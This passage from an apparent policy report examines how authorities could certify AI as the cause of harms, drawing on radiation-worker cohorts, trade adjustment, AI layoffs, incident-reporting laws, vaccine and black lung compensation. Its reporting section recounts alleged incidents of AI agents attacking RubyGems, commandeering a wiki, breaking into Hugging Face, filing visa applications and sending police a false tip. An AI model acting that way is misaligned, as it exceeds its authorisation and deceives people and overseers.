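By April 2026, the government had added 132 groups (Hughes 2026, *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*). Of the 268 petitions received by then, 113 did not qualify for evaluation, and 37 qualified but did not lead to a new group. These figures do not give a simple success rate, because one petition can produce several groups and NIOSH can start the process itself. By August, NIOSH had completed all but one of its evaluations, and the advisory board was reviewing ten petitions (NIOSH 2026). The board's charter runs until March 2028 (PRIA 2026, *CDC Renews Advisory Board Charter on Radiation Worker Health*).

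A typical petition concerns a place and a period. PRIA's *1950s Nuclear Workers in Missouri Seek Special Radiation Benefits Boost* reports one covering people who worked for the United Nuclear Corporation at Hematite, Missouri, between January 1958 and June 1965. Such a boundary is easy to check but can be unfair to workers just outside it, since someone who left after 200 days may have received a higher dse than someone who stayed for 300.

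Cohort membership gives little help to workers whose cancer is not among the 22, such as those with prostate cancer. They must still go through the individual calculation, which uses whatever part of their dose NIOSH can estimate, even though the government has already accepted that the full dose is unknowable.

The cohort is the best of the four models for AI harms where the evidence has disappeared. Suppose a hospital deleted all its mammogram logs for 2025, and a laboratory later found a fault in the software version the hospital had used. Nobody could establish which radiologists saw a wrong rating. A certifier could add to the cohort every patient screened there that year whose tumour was visible on the original scan. This would go further than presuming what a single missing log would have shown, because it would treat causation as proven for the whole group. The certifier should therefore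 require strong evidence that the fault could do harm, and proof that individual cases cannot be reconstructed.

### Job losses from trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave retraining and extended unemployment benefits to Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Under the first version, from 1962, imports had to be the major cause of the job losses, and the government certified no groups of workers until 1969. In 1974 Congress changed the test to require only that imports had "contributed importantly", which the law defined as an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other.

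A few workers, their union, their employer or a state official could file a petition. Investigators from the Department of Labor then asked the employer for sales and production figures, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imported goods. A certification covered the whole group, so no worker had to prove that imports had caused their own job loss. The group included people laid off up to a year before the petition and up to two years after the decision.

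The Department of Labor received more than 2,000 petitions a year in the mid-2000s. GAO reported in 2007 that the department had certified about two thirds of those it investigated over the previous three years, and had denied many of the rest because it found that the workers did not produce an "article". Petition volumes later fell, and in fiscal 2021 the department certified about 800 petitions, covering roughly 107,000 workers.

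Whether a petition was approved depended partly on who investigated it. The department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved noticeably more than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators, and estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000. That is also a rough measure of what a false denial cost a worker, at least in borderline groups.

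Courts also found problems with the Department of Labor's decisions. The department refused to certify former software workers at Computer Sciences Corporation because it counted software as an article only if it was on a disk or another physical medium. The workers sued, the Court of International Trade rejected the distinction in 2006, and the department changed its policy. In another case that year, former employees of BMC Software obtained a certification only after they sued and the department reconsidered. Judge Ridgway criticised a pattern of inadequate investigations that the department corrected only when workers went to court. The 40-day limit may have contributed, since investigators relied heavily on what employers told them and had little time to check it.

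The programme shrank in July 2021, when temporary rules that covered service workers expired. A year later a termination clause took effect, and the department stopped certifying new groups. Workers it had already certified could continue to receive benefits. The programme does not appear to have been renewed, so American workers who lose their jobs to trade now depend on the same general unemployment and training programmes as everyone else.

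### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

A similar programme for AI would have to cover two kinds of job loss. A firm may replace its own staff with software, which resembles moving a factory abroad. Or it may lose customers to another company's AI product, which resembles losing them to imports. The education company Chegg reported the second kind in October 2025, when it blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google for cutting about 45 per cent of its workforce.

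The available counts come mainly from employers' own explanations. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month across the economy.

New York's figures are much lower. Since March 2025 the state has asked employers that file notices of large layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason, and to name the technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it in almost a year. New York has about 6 per cent of the country's jobs, so if the layoffs in Goldman's count were spread evenly across the country and over time, the state would have had about 3,600 of them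 in a year. Some would have been too small to require a notice, but that is unlikely to explain a count of zero.

Employers have reasons to give different answers to different audiences. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient with AI than that its sales are weak, while ticking a box on a government form could bring bad publicity or, one day, a levy. Managers may also disagree or change their minds. When Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources described AI as transformative. Two days later, its chief executive told investors that AI was not really behind the cuts, at least not yet.

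Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its dismissals. It can report that it bought a chatbot and dismissed 100 people, but it has to guess how many it would have dismissed without the chatbot. The cause is even harder for an employer to judge when AI has drawn its customers elsewhere, because the customers know why they left but the employer may not. An employer's statement is therefore good evidence that AI was involved in a decision, but weak evidence that the decision would have been different without it.

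Federal proposals rely on the same kind of statement. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, along with hiring, retraining and vacancies left unfilled because of AI. It does not appear to have become law. Compulsory reports would give more complete coverage than press releases, but a company would still decide for itself which layoffs to call AI-related. The department would learn more by asking for facts it could check, such as which tasks the company had automated, when the software went into use, and how much work each employee handled before and after.

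Suppose a call centre employs 400 people who each handle 1,000 enquiries a month. The company loses some customers, and monthly enquiries fall from 400,000 to 340,000. It also introduces a chatbot that resolves 100,000 of the remaining enquiries, so it needs only 240 people and lays off 160. Without the chatbot, it would have needed 340 people and laid off 60. AI therefore accounts for 100 of the 160 layoffs, but nobody can say which 100. Certifying the whole group would produce 60 false awards and prevent 100 false denials. This is worthwhile if a false denial is more than 0.6 times as bad as a false award.

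If the chatbot resolved only 20,000 enquiries, the company would lay off 80 people, and AI would account for 20 of those layoffs. Certification would be justified only if a false denial were more than three times as bad as a false certification. Investigators could easily disagree about whether a one-quarter share "contributed importantly". A law that set a minimum share would leave them less room to disagree, although they would still have to estimate AI's share.

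Someone who loses a job because of weak sales needs the same help as someone replaced by a chatbot, so a benefits and retraining programme open to all displaced workers would be simpler and would avoid these errors. Certifying the cause is easier to defend if AI firms are to pay for the help, or if legislators want reliable figures on how many jobs AI is eliminating. To get those figures, though, carefully investigating a random sample of layoffs would be cheaper and more accurate than a petition system, which only counts people who apply.

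### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations suffered technology failures, some of which affected people around the world. The table follows the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and adds the finding a certifier could have made after a week.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation given | Finding on AI |
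|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Failure during a server upgrade, which the company traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | No evidence of an AI cause |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its network | No evidence of an AI cause |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage | Cause unknown |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug that affected internal hardware systems | No evidence of an AI cause |
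| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | No evidence of an AI cause |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | Cause unknown |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, and, according to the director of national intelligence, security patching | Possible indirect contribution |

People looked for a common explanation almost at once. The headline of an 18 November article, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), presupposed an AI connection. By then the Trump administration had said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by criminals or other attackers. An early version of the Associated Press report, from 19 November, attributed the problems to what appeared to be routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions (Grantham-Philips and colleagues).

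A bug at a bank and a faulty network fix at Microsoft are positive evidence that the failures had separate causes, although a lack of evidence for a common cause after one week does not rule one out. The cluster may also have looked larger than it was. Marriott's sign-in trouble probably attracted more attention after several big outages had made the news than it would have in a quiet month.

The NSA's failure is the hardest to classify. AI had recently helped to find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching after the resulting alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. By his account, AI contributed to the outage, which might pass a but-for test if nobody else would have found the flaws by then. It would fail a malfunction test, because the AI did its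 job well. A compensation fund that paid for such outages would charge AI firms for the side effects of fixing dangerous flaws, without crediting them for the attacks that the patches prevented. An incident register could still record the connection, because regulators would want to know if hurried patching was becoming a common cause of failure.

Officials would also have needed to ask whether a person or an AI tool wrote the software changes that failed. If an AI coding tool wrote JPMorgan's bug or Apple's update, AI was much more directly involved than in the NSA's case. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The other explanations in the Associated Press report do not address this. Within the first week, a certifier with legal powers could have demanded the record of each change, including who had reviewed it. Without that record, the certifier should have described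 the explanations as the companies' own accounts.

After seven days, a certifier could have published a statement like this: "Seven organisations reported failures between 11 and 17 November. We have no evidence of a common cause or of an attack. We are not certifying AI as the cause of any of them. An official has connected the NSA's failure to patches for flaws that AI helped find, and we are checking this. We have asked all seven for records of the software changes involved."

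Such a statement should name the incidents it covers. On 24 November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. A certifier that had declared November's disruptions free of cyberattacks would have had to retract its finding. Listing the seven outages instead would have let it keep the finding and open a separate file for the breach.

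## Making provisional findings under a deadline

The sample statement about the November outages is a provisional finding, an early causal classification that an authority can revise as evidence arrives. Authorities need such findings because the public wants an answer within days, while a software replay or a panel of radiologists can take months. People may treat the first answer as final, but an authority can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what each finding means, what it permits and when officials must review it.

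### Five findings and what each one permits

Drug-safety reviewers' categories are a good starting point. The scheme below is invented, and its cut-offs roughly follow the earlier illustrative thresholds of 20 per cent for an investigation and 91 per cent for a penalty.

| Finding | Estimated chance that AI caused the harm | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Above 90% | Pay in full, order a recall, and start penalty proceedings, in which it must still prove a breach |
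| Likely | 50 to 90% | Pay in full, warn other users, and restrict the system temporarily |
| Possible | 20 to 50% | Investigate, demand records, and make an interim payment for urgent needs |
| Unlikely | Below 20% | Refuse payment and close the file, but keep it to compare with later reports |
| Cannot be assessed | No credible estimate | Look for other evidence, and apply any presumption about missing records |

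Officials should record the estimate as well as the label, because the threshold for full payment may fall inside a category. Under the earlier 33 per cent threshold, for instance, a claim estimated at 40 per cent would qualify for full payment even though the finding is only "possible".

The last category prevents the common mistake of recording "unlikely" because evidence is missing, which would, for example, benefit a hospital that has lost its logs.

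A temporary restriction can cost a firm a lot, and up to half of "likely" findings could be wrong. The authority should impose a restriction only when the system could soon hurt someone else, and it should lapse at the next review unless officials renew it.

### From first report to closure

Suppose the hospital reports the woman's missed tumour on 1 March. The same day, an official orders the hospital and the software company to preserve the scan, the logs and a working copy of the software. The official should not wait for a finding before giving this order, because routine deletion could destroy the evidence first.

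By 3 March, the hospital's invoice confirms that it used the software on her scan. The official then has until 8 March to make a provisional finding. Article 73 of the AI Act gives national authorities the same seven days to take appropriate measures after a firm notifies them of an incident. Earlier tests of this faulty version suggest a probability of one third, so the official records "possible, 33 per cent".

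The official reviews the finding on 1 April, 1 June and 1 September, and publishes the result each time even if nothing has changed. By April, the log shows that the radiologist opened the software's rating before recording an opinion. By June, the panel of radiologists has raised the probability to 71 per cent, and the finding becomes "likely". The official closes the file in September with the finding still "likely" rather than "confirmed", because no test can establish what this radiologist would have seen without the rating.

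Each update should show the previous finding and the reason for the change. Downgrades need as much publicity as upgrades, or a firm could remain under suspicion long after the evidence has cleared it.

### Reporting duties in force in December 2026

This sequence starts with a report. The main laws differ on which events firms must report and how quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had required reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the most advanced models.

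| Law | Events that firms must report | Deadline | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm involving a high-risk system, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Yes |
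| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules have been postponed. Providers therefore owe no reports under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest, even though the article still carries its original start date of 2 August 2026. Once the duty applies, a firm that fails to report could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

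The duty on providers of general-purpose models was not postponed and has applied since August 2025. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to a European Parliament timeline based on European Commission data. The Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign, gives the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the code's deadlines for a first report: two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Providers then update their reports every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

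The Code also separates facts from causal analysis. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the response, as far as the provider knows them. The root cause analysis can come later, so an official can start work on provisional findings before anyone understands why the model behaved as it did.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could expose incidents that a developer never reported, which a shorter reporting deadline cannot do.

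### A clock that the firm controls

Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider can therefore delay its deadline by investigating slowly.

The 15-day limit is supposed to prevent this by running from the day the provider or deployer "becomes aware of the serious incident", whatever the provider has concluded about the cause. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a listed harm, so being aware of one involves a judgment about cause. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that a lender using its credit-scoring software has wrongly refused hundreds of loans, and concludes on 1 June that the software was probably responsible. If awareness means knowing about the refusals, the report was due by 16 March. If it means knowing that the software led to them,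 the provider could argue that the 15 days began in June.

The rule for deaths is better because the provider must report "as soon as it suspects" a causal relationship, though an authority would still have trouble proving when an employee began to suspect one. Under the draft guidance, the duty to report passes to the deployer if the provider fails to answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

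Under the Code, the time limit starts earlier, when the provider learns that its model was involved. That is easier to check, but the incident must still be serious. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) reports that the researchers accused the agents of trying to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the accusation. A European Commission spokesperson said the company had not filed a formal report.

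OpenAI may have been right that it owed no report, because nobody has shown serious harm. But a firm can end the matter by failing to confirm an allegation. Under the American crash-reporting order, the allegation itself would have started the reporting period. An AI authority could similarly require a brief notice whenever a firm knows of a serious harm, or a credible allegation of one, and has evidence that its system was involved. In the RubyGems case, the authority could then have recorded the agents' involvement as confirmed and the attempted attack as "cannot be assessed", and demanded the logs.

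Firms also need to record events that fall below the reporting threshold. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code requires providers to consider near misses when they assess risks, although the AI Act never mentions them. Hennis's main example was a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a discussion forum. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the case is hard to fit into the Act's definition. Hennis thought OpenAI had reported it anyway, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not.

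### Models that nobody has released

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Future incidents may fall outside the duty to notify, as Herbosch warned.

The Act may leave a gap for models that a company is still testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that the reporting duty and related safety duties may therefore not apply to a model that a company has never offered to customers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

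However, the Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, as act legal notes, so a provider that has signed it would find it hard to ignore an incident involving a test version of a model already on sale. This argument is weaker for an entirely new model, and a company can decline to sign the Code.

The exclusion makes some sense for paperwork about a prototype that stays in the laboratory, but little for incident reports, because the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same however many users the model had. A better rule would require a report whenever a model affects systems or people outside the company's control, even if the model is unreleased.

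California's SB 53 has a different gap. It covers loss of control over a model only if that loss causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face incident injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the incident under the clause on deception, but that clause excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers may fill gaps in past reports, but the Commission can ask only about incidents it already suspects or has read about.

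### Immediate disclosure without a stated penalty

The White House took a much broader approach on 9 October 2026, when its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The statement came after Anthropic disclosed several incidents it had found in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and a department official said nobody had compromised its systems. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

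These incidents would probably not count under SB 53, but the White House demand covers them because it requires only that a model was involved, and it includes unreleased models. The statement does not define an incident, specify when the reporting period starts or set a penalty. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, more than a week after it found the incidents. Whether that was "immediate" depends on what the task force expects a company to check before reporting.

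Officials called disclosure "not optional", but it is unclear what law would let them punish a company that stays silent. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. A company worried about its relationship with the government may comply anyway, but a small developer with no government contracts has less reason to.

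A requirement to report "immediately" could also produce worse information. A company that reports within an hour may not know which model was responsible, and one that fears making a public mistake may wait and later claim it was still checking. A 72-hour limit for the basic facts, followed by fixed dates for the causal analysis, would be easier to obey and enforce.

### The vaccine programme's 240-day limit

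Speed matters even more to an injured person than to a regulator, and it was one of the main reasons Congress created the vaccine programme. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a claim. Lawmakers thought quick and reliable payment helped justify limiting what claimants could recover.

Engstrom (2015), in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, reports that the programme met the limit for fewer than 5 per cent of petitions. Of petitions filed before 1999, 14 per cent received a decision within a year. Of those filed between 1999 and March 2014, about half took more than five years, and the average was about five and a half years. The parents of a baby who died five days after a hepatitis B vaccination filed a claim in August 1999 and lost in November 2010, in a 130-page ruling.

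Engstrom compares this average of 66 months with 25.6 months for ordinary injury lawsuits that end in a judgment. The comparison makes the programme look slower than it was for a typical claimant, because the average covers only about 8,800 petitions and parents filed more than 5,600 autism claims, most of which waited for years while the programme decided test cases. For claims filed since 2009, the average fell to 1.6 years, which is still more than twice the legal limit and is an underestimate because it leaves out claims that were still pending.

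Engstrom traces the delays to several causes. The programme expected about 1,000 claims for injuries from before it opened but received 4,500. The autism claims arrived just as it was clearing that backlog. As HHS got more money for lawyers and experts, it contested more claims, so claimants needed more evidence and more time. Claimants also often asked for extensions. But GAO found that in most cases the court took over a year to decide after it had all the evidence.

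A court that handles only one kind of case is especially vulnerable to a surge because it cannot move staff from quieter areas of work. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the same problem when a court decision forced it to reconsider 260,000 claims. Its average processing time rose from 161 days in 2009 to 260 in 2012. An AI fund would also be vulnerable, since one faulty update to a popular product could injure thousands of people in a week.

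The vaccine programme is far from meeting its 240-day target. It receives about 1,240 new petitions a year, so roughly 800 would be pending at any time if each took 240 days. More than 3,400 are pending, which implies an average of about two and three quarter years per petition. The law allows eight special masters. Each receives about 155 new petitions a year and would have to finish three a week to stop the backlog growing.

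HHS also has 90 days to respond to a petition, more than a third of the total time allowed, and often gets an extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). When a claim takes too long, the claimant may leave the programme and sue. The programme loses nothing if that happens, but the claimant gives up a presumption of causation for a lawsuit that would be harder to win, which helps explain why the deadline has had so little effect.

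### The backlog of COVID-19 claims

People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury must claim through the separate countermeasures programme, which received fewer than 600 claims before 2020. By April 2025 it had received 13,764 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had decided only 4,111 of them (30 per cent), leaving 9,653 undecided.

HHS runs this programme without special masters or hearings, but this simpler procedure did not prevent a backlog. HHS has never published a table for COVID-19 vaccines, so every claimant has to prove causation individually under the strict evidence standard described earlier. A table entry for a well-studied reaction, such as a severe allergic reaction within hours of the injection, could have let officials decide some of these claims quickly.

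The programme has stricter time limits for claimants than for its officials. Claimants must generally file within a year of the vaccination, but if officials take more than a year to decide, claimants still cannot sue the manufacturer unless they can show wilful misconduct. They do not even have the weak remedy available in the vaccine programme, which is the right to leave.

By June 2026 the programme had decided almost twice as many claims, but its approval rate was about 2 per cent, so the faster decisions have mostly been refusals. An AI fund that measured its officials only by the number of files they closed could get a similar result, because refusing a claim with missing records is quicker than looking for the records.

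### Paying before the decision

A programme can pay some money before it decides a claim. California's workers' compensation system requires employers to authorise medical treatment within one working day of receiving a claim form, and to cover up to $10,000 of it until they accept or reject the claim. In October 2022 the British government made interim payments of £100,000 to people infected by contaminated blood and to bereaved partners, more than 18 months before the public inquiry published its final report. There was already little dispute about what had caused the infections, so the British example is more useful for deciding how to meet urgent need than how to handle uncertain causation.

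Suppose an AI fund pays $5,000 to each of 1,000 claimants with a "possible" or "likely" finding, and 600 of them eventually win. The fund deducts the $5,000 from their final awards, so these early payments add nothing to its total cost. The other 400 keep $2 million in all. Recovering this money from people who are ill or out of work would be expensive and might deter others from applying, so the fund should ask for repayment only in cases of fraud. Spread over all 1,000 claimants, the $2 million comes to $2,000 each, which is a reasonable price for helping 600 injured people perhaps two years sooner.

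Some compensation schemes treat a claim as valid if the decision-maker misses its deadline. California presumes that an injury is covered if the employer or its insurer does not reject the claim within 90 days. The insurer can then rebut the presumption only with evidence it could not reasonably have found within that period. New Zealand's accident scheme also treats a claim as accepted if officials miss the legal time limit.

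This rule gives the authority a strong reason to act, but it can be very expensive during a surge of claims. If the vaccine programme had automatically accepted 5,600 autism claims and paid $100,000 for each, it would have spent $560 million on injuries that vaccines had not caused, according to the rulings in its own test cases. The rule also works better for an insurer than for a public fund, because an insurer pays for its own delays and can hire more staff, while an AI fund's contributors would pay for delays they did not cause.

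There is a smaller risk that officials will refuse claims just to stop the clock, as the Californian administrators' experience with COVID-19 claims suggests.

In the hypothetical fund with 10,000 claims, AI caused the harm in 30 per cent of cases. If officials had not reached 1,000 typical claims by the deadline, accepting them automatically would produce 300 correct awards and 700 false ones. Automatic acceptance is worthwhile only if a false denial is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false award. For small claims that appear to meet a table entry, the proportion of correct awards would probably be much higher, so automatic acceptance makes sense. For other claims, the fund should instead make an interim payment if it misses the deadline. In both cases, the deadline should be paused while the claimant gathers records, because the fund should not pay for a delay the claimant requested.

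### Reports that are not admissions

Firms will report sooner if a report does not commit them to a view of the cause. Under the Code of Practice, "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". American medical device rules similarly provide that a manufacturer's report is not an admission that its device caused an injury.

Such a rule is useful because it prevents a lawyer from arguing that a company must have been at fault because it filed a report. But it does not stop the lawyer from using the facts in the report, or the regulator from investigating them. Hennis thinks the Code's clause lets a company survive filing a report, though not without consequences.

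Some laws offer more protection. In the United States, courts hearing damages claims cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the probable cause of an accident, although lawyers can use factual material its investigators collected. The board can therefore publish a view on the cause without deciding who pays.

An AI authority could adopt the same division for its provisional findings. A court or compensation fund would give no weight to the label "possible" or to the fact that a firm had reported an incident, but it could use the logs and test results. Keeping the logs from claimants might persuade a few more firms to report, but the woman with the missed tumour could then not obtain the only record of when her radiologist saw the software's rating.

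## Hearing rebuttals and appeals

The hospital or the software company may also use the radiologist's log against the woman, to argue that the software made no difference. Once a presumption applies, a programme has to decide who may contest it, what they must show, who has to produce the evidence, and whether to pay the claimant during the dispute. American black lung benefits are the best-documented example. Congress created a presumption for coal miners, repealed it and brought it back, and mining companies have challenged it in court since the 1970s.

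### Three standards of rebuttal

Suppose a programme presumes that the software caused the woman's missed tumour. Under the weakest standard, the hospital only has to produce some contrary evidence. The presumption then disappears, and the woman must prove causation without it. The US programme for injured dockworkers has a rule of this kind. It presumes that the law covers a claim "in the absence of substantial evidence to the contrary", according to the Department of Labor's *20 C.F.R. Part 718, Subpart D*.

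The vaccine programme is stricter, because the government must prove that something else more likely caused the injury. The black lung programme is stricter still, and can require a mining company to show that the disease played no part in the miner's disability. The table applies each standard to evidence the hospital might offer.

| Hospital's evidence | Some contrary evidence | Another cause more likely | No contribution |
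|---|---|---|---|
| An expert testifies that the tumour was hard to see | Presumption ends | Presumption stands | Presumption stands |
| Seven of ten other radiologists miss it on her scan without the software | Presumption ends | Presumption ends | Presumption stands |
| A log shows that her radiologist recorded a negative reading before opening the software's rating | Presumption ends | Presumption ends | Presumption ends |

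The panel of radiologists does not meet the strictest standard because the rating may still have reassured her radiologist.

A programme also has to decide whether statistics alone can rebut a presumption. In the original mammogram example, radiologists would have missed 100 of the 150 tumours without the software. A provider could use that figure to argue in every case that another cause was more likely, and this argument would defeat all 150 claims, including the 50 valid ones. But legislators who set the payment threshold at 33 per cent already knew that most of these awards would be false. Rebuttals should therefore require evidence about the particular scan, or each hearing will reopen the choice of threshold. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations' black lung rule, *20 CFR 718.305* (2013), does not let a company rebut the presumption by showing that the miner has a disabling obstructive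 lung disease "of unknown origin".

### Fifteen years underground

A miner who claims black lung benefits normally has to prove that they have pneumoconiosis (the medical name for the disease), that coal mining caused it, that they have a totally disabling lung impairment, and that the disease contributed substantially to that disability. In 1972 Congress made this easier for people who had worked at least 15 years in underground mines. If they can show a totally disabling lung impairment, the law presumes that pneumoconiosis caused it. If a miner has the most severe form of the disease, which doctors can identify from large marks on an X-ray, the law presumes total disability and allows no rebuttal.

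Twenty-two mining companies argued that these and other parts of the law were unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the presumptions in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co* (1976). For laws about economic matters, the Court required only "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". It found that connection in the Surgeon General's testimony that the disease became steadily more common after 15 years underground.

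The companies objected that years of work are a poor measure of exposure, since some mines are dustier than others. The Court replied that Congress did not have to make miners prove how much dust they had breathed, because that would be hard for them. A company could rebut the presumption with records of low dust levels. The same reasoning supports the presumptions described earlier about missing logs.

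Congress had also barred officials from refusing a claim solely because of a negative chest X-ray. In one study, autopsies found the disease in about a quarter of some 200 miners whose X-rays had shown none. The Court recognised that relying on X-rays would lead to false denials and restricting their use would lead to false awards, and it let Congress decide which risk to accept.

The rational-connection test does not require the presumed fact to be more likely than not, so it would probably allow a presumption that is correct in only a third of cases if legislators had a reason for accepting that many errors.

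Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back problem, applied for Social Security disability benefits. Officials consulted a published grid that combined physical ability, age, education and work experience, concluded that she could do other work, and refused her claim. An appeals court wanted the government to name specific jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the agency could settle by regulation whether suitable jobs existed, as long as each claimant could present evidence about her own abilities and argue that the grid did not fit her case.

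That decision interpreted the Social Security Act, not the Constitution, but it is a useful model for certifying facts about a software version. If a published test result counted against patients, each patient would still need a chance to show that the test did not cover her situation, for instance because her hospital had used different settings.

### The dispute over "no part"

Congress abolished the 15-year presumption for claims filed from 1982 onwards. It restored the presumption in March 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act, for claims filed after 1 January 2005 that were still pending. Under the Department of Labor's *Regulations Implementing the Byrd Amendments to the Black Lung Benefits Act* (2013), a company rebutting the presumption must show either that the miner does not have black lung disease or that the disease caused "no part" of the disability.

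The companies objected to this rule because the statute limits how "the Secretary" may rebut the presumption, and the Supreme Court had read those words literally in *Usery*, so the limit did not bind companies. They wanted to win by showing that the disease was not a "substantially contributing cause" of the disability.

The dispute reached a federal appeals court in the case of Page Bender, who had worked underground for 21 years, smoked heavily for more than 40 and lost part of a lung to cancer. Three doctors testifying for the company agreed that Bender had pneumoconiosis but blamed his disability on smoking, cancer and its treatment. One put the contribution from mining at "zero percent". The administrative judge gave two of these opinions little weight because the doctors had not explained how they could rule out coal dust as a cause, and preferred the opinion of Bender's expert to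 that of the third doctor.

In *West Virginia CWP Fund v. Page Bender, Jr* (2015), Judge Keenan upheld both the award and the rule. The court held that the department could specify what companies had to prove because the statute did not. Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2013. The 2015 decision relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but let earlier decisions based on it stand.

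Keenan also thought the companies' standard would put miners back at "square one", which overstates the problem. Even under that standard, the company would have carried the burden of proof, so a miner would have won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The "no part" rule both moves the burden and changes the causal test, so that even a minor contribution is enough, whereas a miner without the presumption must prove a substantial one.

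Under the "no part" standard, as Keenan explains, a company has to prove only that the absence of any contribution is more likely than not. That can still be very hard when several causes damage the same lungs. In a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2023), another company relied on evidence from one of the doctors who had testified against Bender and failed to rebut the presumption.

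This standard makes sense for miners with a disabling lung condition and at least 15 years underground, since dust probably did some harm to most of them. It would be a poor choice for AI systems that advise people because, like the contribution test, it has no lower limit on how small a contribution counts. The hospital could hardly ever win unless it had recorded the radiologist's opinion before the software's rating appeared. An AI programme should normally decide whether another cause was more likely, and require evidence about the individual case.

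### Approval rates before and after

The Department of Labor publishes its approval rate as a share of the claims it decides on the merits, excluding claims that people withdrew or abandoned. The table combines the annual figures in the department's *Division of Coal Mine Workers' Compensation (DCMWC)*.

| Fiscal years | Approvals per year | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, mostly before the restoration | 520 | 20% |
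| 2011–2014, after it | 687 | 20% |
| 2015–2019 | 1,172 | 31% |
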